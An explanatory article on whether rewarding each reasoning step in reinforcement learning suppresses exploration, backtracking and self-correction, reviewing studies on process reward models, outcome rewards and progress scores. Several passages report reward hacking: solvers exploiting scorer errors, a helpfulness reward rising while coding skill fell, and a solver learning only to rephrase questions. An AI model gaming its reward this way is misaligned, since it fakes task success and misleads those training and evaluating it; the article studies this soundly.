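# Does rewarding each correct step suppress exploration, backtracking and self-correction in AI reasoning?

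## Step rewards, outcome rewards and what counts as backtracking

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. Developers improve traces by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The score may depend only on the final answer, or it may also include a reward for each correct step. Critics suspect that rewarding steps trains away the habit of trying an approach, seeing it fail and going back, which hard problems need.

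*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which LLaMA 3.3 70B corrects an error while solving a school math problem. Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for her first 40 hours in a week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and the task is to find her pay for a 45-hour week. The model starts with 40 × 10 = 400 dollars. The next step wrongly puts overtime at 1.5 times the regular rate, or 15 dollars an hour. The model then refers back to the 1.2 in the problem and replaces 15 with 12. Five overtime hours at 12 dollars add 60, so the answer is 460 dollars. Without the correction, it would have been 475.

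Silver and colleagues planted the mistake. They had LLaMA write the first 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), used a larger model to corrupt them, and then had LLaMA continue as though the corrupted text were its own.

### One mark for the trace or one for each step

To train the model on a problem like this, we have it write several traces, a checker scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A widely used formula, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), measures how much better or worse a trace is by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four traces for Eliza's problem. Three reach 460 and get a reward of 1, and one reaches 475 and gets 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct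 trace gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

This is an outcome reward. It is easy to assign, because a program can compare two numbers and nobody has to read the working. But every token in a trace gets the same score. If one of the three successful traces is the one above, the false line about 1.5 and its repair both get +0.58. In the failed trace, the correct 400 gets −1.73. Much of this misplaced credit averages out over many samples, because the false line appears more often in traces that fail, but averaging gets harder as traces grow. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives trace lengths of around 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, with one score for the whole trace. Working out which steps made the difference is the credit-assignment problem. Another problem, described in *InT* (2026), is that when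 every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores in the group are zero and the model learns nothing, even from attempts that were partly sound.

A step reward is a score given to each step. The 400 gets a good score and the 15 a bad one, whatever happens later. Step rewards are also discussed under the names process rewards and process supervision, and a model trained to produce the scores is a process reward model, or PRM. It is less obvious what score the repairing line should get, and under some labelling conventions everything after the first mistake counts as wrong.

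### Where step scores come from

The first step labels came from human annotators. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of step and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% for a model trained on final answers alone and 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions.

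But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a false step, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. In one such solution, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It finds that he uses six a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and reaches the correct answer of 12.

Uesato and colleagues then added reward models, both to train the solver and to pick among its solutions. The share of correct answers that relied on incorrect steps fell to 3.8% with a PRM and to 3.4% with a reward model trained only on final-answer labels, a difference well within the noise. The second reward model had apparently learned to check steps without step labels, since its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to school mathematics,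 where incorrect steps seldom lead to correct answers.

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and released them as PRM800K. Their model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the solution the PRM selected was right 78.2% of the time. On fresh exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, a scorer trained on outcomes 63.8%, and a simple majority vote 61.3%. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to easier credit assignment, because step labels show where a solution went wrong, which a scorer trained on outcomes has to infer.

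This result has little bearing on backtracking, though people often cite it as the case for step rewards. Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver on the PRM's scores. The 78.2% measures how well the PRM chooses among finished traces, and a PRM that does this very well can still have side effects when a model trains against it.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so later work turned to Monte Carlo labels. A model finishes a partial solution many times, and the label records how often the result is correct. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a step counts as reliable if continuations from it often reach the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) describes a typical recipe with eight continuations per partial solution. If three succeed, the label is 3/8.

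A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of success from a given step onward, whereas a correctness score measures whether the step itself is true or valid. After Silver and colleagues corrupted the openings of GSM8K solutions, LLaMA 3.3 70B still reached the right answer 43.1% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 89.3% of the time. A Monte Carlo label for a typical corrupted opening would therefore be about 0.4 if LLaMA completed the solution and about 0.9 if R1 did, even though the mistake is equally false in both cases. The change in the chance of success from one step to the next is a progress score.

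The third source is a language model acting as judge. Some judges, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls generative PRMs, write a critique of each step before scoring it. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends this from mathematics to answers built on retrieved documents, where the judge must check each step against its source as well as its logic. A judge may not need training on step labels. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in mathematical solutions, combining their accuracy on flawed and sound solutions into one score. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning without step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7. The best purpose-built PRM scored 78.3. The same models did much worse at judging their own answers to very hard problems, where fewer than one in ten of the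 solutions they approved was correct.

DeepSeek-R1 also shifted the field's default to outcome rewards. Its developers rewarded correct final answers and reported that process reward models (PRMs) had brought no significant gain on complex reasoning. Another concern about PRMs is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. A PRM is a trained model that misjudges some steps, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver trained directly on its scores can learn to exploit those errors.

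Researchers are still working on credit assignment, however. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, some of which don't need a separate scorer. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a paper from Meta, the model identifies the faulty step in its own failed trace, returns to it, and samples several new continuations. Differences in their final answers then show how good the choice at that point was. This method beat the standard one, which spreads a single reward over the whole trace.

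### Three claims in one question

The charge that step rewards suppress exploration, backtracking and self-correction bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One possible effect is that models try fewer different approaches. This may show across attempts, when separate tries at a problem all look alike, or within a trace, when the model settles on its first idea without comparing it with alternatives. The usual measure across attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but with eight attempts A reaches 99.6% and B is still at 50%. If one model falls behind another only at large k,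 that suggests it is trying fewer approaches. This evidence is indirect, because a model could solve a problem by the same route every time or hit a short answer by luck.

Another claim is that models reverse course less often, and testing it requires defining a reversal. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) separates backtracking, where the model drops an approach after finding an error, from verification, where it only checks a result. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) makes the same distinction when labeling steps, counting a failed check as verification and only the change of direction that follows as backtracking. Eliza's trace contains a self-correction, but it barely qualifies as backtracking because the model redoes one multiplication and keeps its plan. Many studies count a looser category, reflection, meaning any text that re-examines earlier steps. They find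 it by searching for phrases such as "wait" or "let's check", which a model can write without changing anything.

The remaining claim is that models recover less often after making a mistake. The recovery rate measures this as the share of traces containing a mistake that still reach a correct answer.

### Why recovery tells more than reversals

A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to undo. If its reversals drop for that reason alone, it has lost nothing. The table shows an invented case with 100 traces, in which a trace without a mistake always ends in the right answer.

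| Model | Traces with a mistake | Recovery rate | Recoveries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50% | 30 | 70 |
| After training, version A | 20 | 50% | 10 | 90 |
| After training, version B | 40 | 25% | 10 | 70 |

The number of repairs falls from 30 to 10 in both versions. In Version A, this is only because the model makes fewer mistakes. In Version B, the model is also half as likely to recover from a mistake, but its accuracy doesn't drop because it makes fewer of them. The lost ability to recover would lower accuracy on harder problems. If nine traces in ten contained a mistake, a recovery rate of 50% would give 55% correct answers, and a rate of 25% would give about 33%.

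Frequent backtracking can even be a bad sign. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten reasoning models write 16 traces for each question and compared traces on the same question to control for difficulty. For most models, traces that spent more of their length on review were less often correct. The share of steps in abandoned branches was the best predictor of accuracy, and a higher share went with lower accuracy in all ten models. When the researchers cut the failed branches out of incorrect traces and let the models continue, accuracy rose, which suggests that failed branches keep influencing a model after it backtracks. Backtracking may still be useful, because a trace with many abandoned branches is often one in which the model was lost, and the comparison cannot show how the model would have done if it had been unable to backtrack.

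Accuracy on ordinary tests is also a poor guide to recovery. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, the small model Command R7B solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems unaided by any intervention, but only 10.8% after a mistake was planted in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 96.4% to 89.3%. Planting mistakes also addresses a weakness in the recovery rate. When a model stops making easy mistakes, the ones that remain are harder to correct, so its recovery rate can fall even if its skill hasn't. Planting comparable mistakes in every model removes most of that effect. The drawback is that a model can respond differently to text it didn't write. The preview version of QwQ-32B recovered in 66.4% of cases when the corrupted opening was originally its own writing, but in only 24.0% when another model had written it.

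A model may also reach the right answer without visibly correcting a mistake in its trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that R1-family models, given GSM8K traces with planted errors, answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases while the error stayed in the text. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Counting visible reversals would miss nearly all of those recoveries.

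A leftover error does no harm in a school problem, but it can do harm when a model acts in the world. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted 12 models from just after an AI agent had made an error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Without help, even the best model both undid the error and finished the task only 16% of the time.

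Researchers hold three main views on how step rewards affect exploration, backtracking and self-correction. The first is that rewarding each correct step teaches a model to avoid the dead ends and revisions that people and machines go through to solve hard problems. The second is that step rewards can encourage exploration if the score measures progress towards an answer instead of the correctness of each step. The third is that the reward matters less than the starting model, because reinforcement learning mostly amplifies backtracking the model had already learned.

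## The view that step rewards discourage dead ends and revision

The critics' argument against step rewards runs as follows:

1. Training makes a step more likely if it scores well and less likely if it scores badly.
2. A false start earns less than a safe, true step.
3. A solver often can't tell beforehand which starts are false.
4. So training favors safe steps, and a model that makes few false starts gets little practice at recovering from them.

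Premise 1 only describes reinforcement learning, and premise 3 describes much of what makes a problem hard. Premise 3 still matters, because a solver that could foresee its false starts would lose nothing by learning to avoid them. Without that foresight, it can avoid them only by staying away from uncertain approaches, including some that would have worked.

The argument depends most on premise 2, that false starts earn less, but this premise does not always hold. A false start may be a false statement, or it may be a series of true statements that leads nowhere. Suppose a solver works out the first ten cases of a problem to look for a pattern, gets each one right and finds no pattern. Under a correctness score, every line of this dead end earns full marks, because the score penalizes dead ends only if they contain mistakes. It could still steer a model away from approaches where mistakes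 are likely, such as long calculations, and towards ones where they are rare, such as restating the problem. Premise 2 also fails if the score credits a failed attempt for what the solver learned from it, as progress scores are meant to do.

Even when a false start is penalized, a later success can outweigh the penalty. In an invented example, a model can choose a safe approach that solves a problem 40% of the time or a bold one that works 30% of the time. When the bold approach fails, half the time the model notices, goes back and solves the problem another way. A correct answer earns 1. With outcome rewards alone, the bold approach earns an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the safe one 0.40, so training favors the bold one. If each false start carries a penalty of 0.2, which the model incurs on 70% of its bold attempts, the bold approach's average falls to 0.51, still above 0.40. A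 penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.30, and training then favors the safe approach.

The same arithmetic shows how losing practice at recovery could lead to still less practice. If the model's chance of recovering drops from 50% to 20%, the bold approach is worth only 0.44 before any penalty. The penalty of 0.2, which did not change the choice before, now lowers that value to 0.30, which is less than the safe approach is worth.

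These sums apply only if the training method credits a step with everything that follows from it. If it credits each step only with its own score, a bad start gets no credit for a later recovery, and any penalty is enough to discourage it. Whether Premise 2 is true therefore depends on the reward design.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without step rewards

Critics rely most on evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the model's training. It started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet trained on worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer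 inside the right tags. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but didn't ask it to reflect or check its work. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easy levels reached its maximum early in training.

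The preprint also tracks words that suggest reflection. Three experts chose ten, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

This is what the critics would expect. An outcome reward doesn't penalize a false start if the model still reaches the right answer within its length limit. The model began rechecking its work even though training didn't reward rechecking itself, and its scores on hard problems rose at the same time.

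But the word counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The list includes "but" and "however", which often appear in text that re-examines nothing, and a longer trace has more room for all ten words. The spike in "wait" also came close to step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of a trace from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. The reward may still have encouraged the model to use the extra tokens for reflection.

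The best-known evidence is a passage that the developers called an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again.

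In the published passage, the model appears to catch its own mistake, but the equation it abandoned was correct. The passage clearly shows reflection, but it is a poor example of self-correction. The equation's left-hand side factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a), and the second factor yields the only valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model was a few steps from this answer when it started over, and it began with the same step as before. The passage ends before the model reaches an answer.

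The preprint has better evidence that long traces are useful. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% and used 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long trace, solved 24.7% and used 711 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. According to the preprint, separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model writing one long trace can learn from what has already failed. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, but it suggests that a training method that made traces shorter or less exploratory could lower accuracy.

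R1-Zero developed reflection without step rewards, but that doesn't show that step rewards would have prevented it. There was no comparison model trained on the same problems with step rewards added, and such a model might have reflected less, just as much or more. A fair test would train two models from the same base model for the same amount of time, one with step rewards and one without, then plant mistakes in their traces and compare how often each recovers. The base model matters too, since it may already have learned some reflection from its training text.

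R1-Zero supports the more modest claim that outcome rewards are enough for reflection to grow in a large model, so developers don't need step rewards to get it. Even a moderate risk that step rewards suppress revision would be a reason to leave them out, but estimating that risk requires other experiments.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

In a section on unsuccessful attempts, the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for rejecting PRMs. None concerns backtracking, so the rejection doesn't show that DeepSeek agreed with the critics. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automated labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a model to assign rewards encourages reward hacking, and retraining that model takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

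The preprint's criticism of PRMs is also milder than its reputation suggests. The developers found that PRMs were good at picking the best of several answers and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. They give no figures for these trials and say that their failures don't imply that the approach can't work.

In the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues object to any learned reward model for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", so the objection equally covers models that grade only final answers. The case of reward hacking they document came from a model that scored responses for helpfulness, not from a PRM. As training went on, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

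The developers come closer to the suppression argument when they explain their choice of algorithm. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict an unfinished trace's final reward. They note that this prediction gets harder as traces grow longer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. In a test on MATH problems with a smaller model, the developers varied a PPO setting that controls how much training relies on these predictions instead of the final result. At the usual value of 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, which compares each finished trace with others in its group. At 1.0, where the final result counts in full, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

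That finding raises a concern about progress scores, which are also forecasts made from unfinished traces. If a model revises a lot, a forecast made halfway through may be badly wrong, and training on it may reinforce the wrong behavior. But the experiment measured accuracy, not how often the models revised, so it doesn't show whether unreliable forecasts discourage revision or simply slow learning down.

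The developers say in the preprint that training a model to imitate human-written solutions can hold back exploration, because such solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. A model trained this way sees few examples of anyone changing course. With step rewards, by contrast, the model writes its own traces and can, in principle, earn credit for changing course. Whether it does so in practice depends on how the scorer treats the step that makes the correction.

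### Learning to judge steps from final answers

Step rewards might still be worth having if they taught models to spot bad steps, since a model has to notice a mistake before it can correct it. The critics reply that outcome rewards teach this anyway. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B found errors in written solutions more accurately than the best purpose-built PRM. *Is PRM Necessary?*, by Feng and colleagues, reports that QwQ-32B scored 83.7 on this error-finding test, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored only 49.3.

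These scores don't show that outcome rewards alone were responsible. Unlike R1-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 also learned from about 800,000 supervised examples, and its developers had built reflection and checking into the traces it first imitated. Size also matters, since a 7-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating R1 scored 53.0, compared with 73.5 for a PRM of the same size.

In a more controlled experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to solve mathematics problems, using rule-based rewards and no step labels, and tested it repeatedly during training. Its ability to solve problems and to judge other solutions improved together. On GSM8K and MATH, judgment improved sharply within the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because the starting model and the training are both known and the improvement happened during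 the run.

A model has little reason to turn back from a dead end if it judges its wrong solution to be correct, and these judgments are least reliable on the problems where it most needs them. DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it could solve, but 69% of solutions to problems it couldn't. On one problem from a Chinese olympiad, R1 approved 39 of its own 64 solutions, of which 10 were correct. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64, and only 2 were correct.

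Later work supports the idea that outcome rewards can teach step judgment, though in a different setting. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read a solution, write a critique, label each step as valid or not, and then say whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded only the final verdict, but the step labels improved too. With 3,200 training examples, the model's score on the test that Feng and colleagues used rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above a 72-billion-parameter PRM but below OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9.

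However, this was training in judging solutions, not solving problems. It confirms that rewarding the final verdict can improve judgment of the steps before it, as Uesato and colleagues had already seen in a reward model for school mathematics. But it doesn't show that a model picks up the same skill while learning to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter run by Feng and colleagues is still the more direct evidence for that.

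Fan and colleagues also work out when the effect should appear. They derive a minimum for how much a critique must reveal about which steps are valid, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the verdict before the critique − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict that remains once every step label is known

Suppose that, before writing a critique, the model has no idea whether a solution is correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After training, it gets the verdict wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the step labels determine the verdict, the last term is zero and the critique must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing every label still leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the verdict, that minimum drops to 0.03 bits.

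In mathematics, the step labels usually determine the verdict on the final answer. The link is weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many turns and can succeed after a bad step or fail after good ones. The gains were smaller for agents, with the same 4-billion-parameter model improving from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding an agent's first error. Recovery also weakens the link, because a trace with a repaired mistake contains a false step but still ends in the right answer. The more often a solver recovers from its mistakes, the harder it is to tell from its final answers which steps were wrong.

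## The view that rewards for progress encourage exploration

The critics' argument holds only if false starts earn less than safe steps, which depends on what the score measures. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer, regardless of whether the step itself is correct. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds the answer, and that scoring only correctness or relevance could discourage those steps.

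### Measuring progress

Let s stand for the problem plus everything the solver has written so far, and a for its next step. The value of the partial solution, V(s), is the chance that the solver goes on to reach a correct answer. Q(s, a) is the same chance once the solver has written step a. The progress score is the difference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

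If a solver has a 40% chance of success before a step and a 55% chance after it, the step scores +0.15. A true statement scores zero if it leaves the chance at 40%, and it can score below zero if it leads into a long, error-prone calculation. A failed approach can score above zero if the solver learned enough from it to raise its chance of success.

Earlier PRMs built on Monte Carlo labels usually rewarded Q itself. Setlur and colleagues object that Q mixes the merit of a step with the merit of the position it starts from. This matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions by a step, keeps the few with the highest scores and repeats. In one of their examples, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the first started from a more promising partial solution. Adding the progress score to Q lets the search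 keep the second step.

### Choosing a prover

Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, which tries to complete each of the solver's partial solutions. They use a separate model because, as they show, progress scores based on the solver's own completions would in principle produce the same training update as the outcome reward alone.

A very strong prover can succeed from almost anywhere, so its chance of success stays near 100% after both good and bad steps, and both score about zero. Steps also score about zero with a very weak prover, because it fails from almost anywhere, so the useful provers are those of intermediate strength.

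One way to make a stronger prover is to give the solver K tries and keep the best. If the solver succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the solver succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one, a gap of 20 points. With four tries, these rates rise to 76% and 34%, and the gap grows to 42 points. With 32 tries, they rise to almost 100% and 97%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In experiments using beam search with a small model, four tries worked better than two or 32.

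When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's Q instead of its progress, the solver learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so every rephrasing earned a high score. Rewarding progress would have given each one a score of about zero.

A prover can be weaker than the solver. When the solver was a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one. Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much one training update improves the solver. The bound rises when the prover's scores differ widely among the steps the solver might take, and falls when the prover and solver rank those steps very differently.

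They also keep the outcome reward. The effective reward for a step is

Q_solver(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)

where the first term is the solver's own chance of eventual success and α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. A step can therefore lose marks with the prover and still pay off if the solver often recovers after it.

### What the prover-based rewards achieved

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict a prover's progress scores and tested it on the MATH competition problems. Using the model to guide beam search raised accuracy by more than 8% compared with using an outcome-trained verifier to choose among finished solutions, and it was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and required only a sixth to a fifth as many samples to reach the same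 accuracy. Earlier attempts at reinforcement learning with automatically labeled process reward models had gained only 1% or 2%.

The results for repeated attempts bear more directly on exploration. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model rewarded for progress had a pass@k more than 7% higher than the one rewarded for outcomes. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained model did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. Combined with beam search, the progress-trained model used 16 or 32 attempts to solve many problems that the earlier model had failed to solve in 256.

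This is good evidence that a step reward can increase exploration across attempts, and it suggests that outcome rewards can reduce it. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to failed traces, where a progress score can still make useful steps more likely. However, they didn't measure whether the models backtracked more within a trace or recovered from mistakes more often.

Later work casts doubt on whether a separate prover is necessary. In *ProbePO*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure progress using the solver's own continuations from a few points where it seems most uncertain about what to write next. They then shift credit between parts of the trace while keeping its average credit unchanged. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, three models scored 1.7 to 2.9 points higher with this method than with GRPO, the standard outcome-reward method. This gain is compatible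 with the equivalence shown by Setlur and colleagues, which holds for the average update. A real training run uses only a handful of traces per problem, and better measurements partway through those traces can make its updates less noisy.

*ProbePO* gives an example of how a progress score treats a change of direction. The problem is to count the three-step paths between opposite corners of a cube. The model turns to a general search of the cube's graph, then returns to the simpler argument that the path must use each of the three directions once, in any order, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths. An outcome reward would credit both parts equally, but Hu and colleagues' method penalizes the general search and gives the return to the simpler argument more credit than any other part of the trace.

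Training on such scores should make models better at returning from detours, but also less likely to take them. Taking fewer detours helps if they only waste time. But if the solver needed a detour to see the simpler argument, a score taken halfway through would undervalue it. One remedy is to delay scoring until the attempt has finished.

### Scoring whole attempts

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, score larger units. They divide a trace into episodes, each ending when a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts the reasoning. To measure progress, they stop the trace after an episode, tell the model that time is up and see how often its immediate answer is correct. The model receives the rise in that success rate as a bonus for the episode, on top of the outcome reward.

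An episode can earn a bonus even if it contains wrong statements, as long as the model answers better after it than before. According to Qu and colleagues, SCoRe, a 2024 method for training self-correction, was stricter because each new attempt was supposed to contain a better solution.

The bonus stands in for a quantity called cumulative regret. After each episode, one takes the success rate of the best possible solver, subtracts the model's own, and adds up the shortfalls:

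regret = Σ (best possible success rate − model's success rate after the episode)

Suppose the best possible success rate is 100%. One model's success rate after each of four episodes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so its regret is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0. Another model stays at 20% for three episodes and then jumps to 80%, so its regret is 2.6. Both models get the same outcome reward because both end at 80%, but the first would do better if it had to stop early. Regret can't be used directly as a reward because nobody knows the best possible solver. Qu and colleagues instead reward the progress made in each episode.

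They first checked whether existing models make steady progress, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose over the course of traces with six to ten episodes, but in traces with 41 to 45 episodes it often stayed flat and sometimes fell. Long traces tend to come from hard problems, which could explain the slow progress, but not why stopping those traces early and taking a majority vote over several quick answers worked better than letting the model continue. The model apparently had useful information that it failed to use in later episodes.

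The training results show small gains. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward with a penalty for length | 50.8% | not tested |
| Outcome reward with the progress bonus | 55.9% | 47.1% |

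Qu and colleagues correctly describe this as two to three times the gain from outcome rewards, but the difference is about one percentage point. Both models had already learned from reinforcement learning or from a model trained that way, which left less room for improvement. The reduction in length is clearer. The progress-trained R1-Distill model matched its original accuracy on the 2024 AIME with a fifth of the tokens. A simple length penalty also shortened traces, but it lowered accuracy. Rewarding progress seems to have removed reasoning that the models didn't need.

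In a second version, the format requires backtracking. The model writes a solution, identifies the step where it went wrong and rewrites the solution from there. Qu and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1 models this format with examples, then trained them with a bonus for progress. On AIME problems from 1989 to 2023, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way used 1.6 times fewer tokens than one trained with rewards for outcomes. So a step reward is compatible with backtracking and can make it more efficient. But because every trace had to include a revision, the experiment can't show whether the bonus would make a model backtrack more often when the format doesn't require it.

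### Keeping the sound part of a failed trace

Progress scores take a lot of computation to estimate. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use a PRM only to find the first mistake in a failed trace, and the solver gets a partial reward for the sound steps before it. This is a correctness score, since the steps need only be sound, but Liu and colleagues make the same argument for it that other researchers make for rewarding progress, which is that it preserves promising approaches that happened to end badly.

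Failed traces often contain correct steps worth preserving. Of 3,000 failed traces that Liu and colleagues examined, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the part before the mistake made up 34% of the trace on average. They also had a model try 30 problems from the 2025 AIME 32 times each. On eight of the problems it failed every time, the model reached at least one correct answer when it continued 32 times from each sound opening. This shows that some of the failed attempts began well, although the comparison favors the openings because 32 failed traces can supply up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 continuations, against 32 attempts from scratch.

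Their argument about diversity starts with two attempts that take different approaches. The first succeeds. The second takes two sound steps and then makes a mistake, although a different third step would have led to the answer. An outcome reward makes the whole first attempt more likely and the whole second attempt less likely. The prefix reward encourages both openings and discourages only the mistake. The probability taken from the mistake goes to other continuations of the same opening, including the one that works, so the model keeps two ways of solving the problem.

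The arithmetic shows when this protection applies. A correct trace earns 1, the sound opening of a failed trace earns 0.5, and everything after the mistake earns 0. Training then subtracts the group's average. In a group of four traces of equal length, if the sound opening makes up a third of each failed trace, each failed trace averages about 0.17.

| Correct traces out of four | Group average | Credit for a sound opening in a failed trace | Credit after the mistake |
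|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.79 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

When correct answers are rare, a reward for progress makes the sound opening steps of a failed attempt more likely. Unlike an outcome reward, it still distinguishes those steps from the rest of the attempt when every attempt fails. On an easier problem, where three of four attempts succeed, even the sound steps of the failed attempt become less likely, though their probability falls less than that of the mistake. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues prevent this by not letting the credit for sound opening steps fall below zero.

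They also prove a result for a simple tree of H steps in which few paths lead to the answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2^H/H when learning from outcomes, but no faster than H with the prefix reward. For 20 steps, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20. Real problems are less clear-cut than such a tree, and real PRMs sometimes misidentify where the first mistake occurs.

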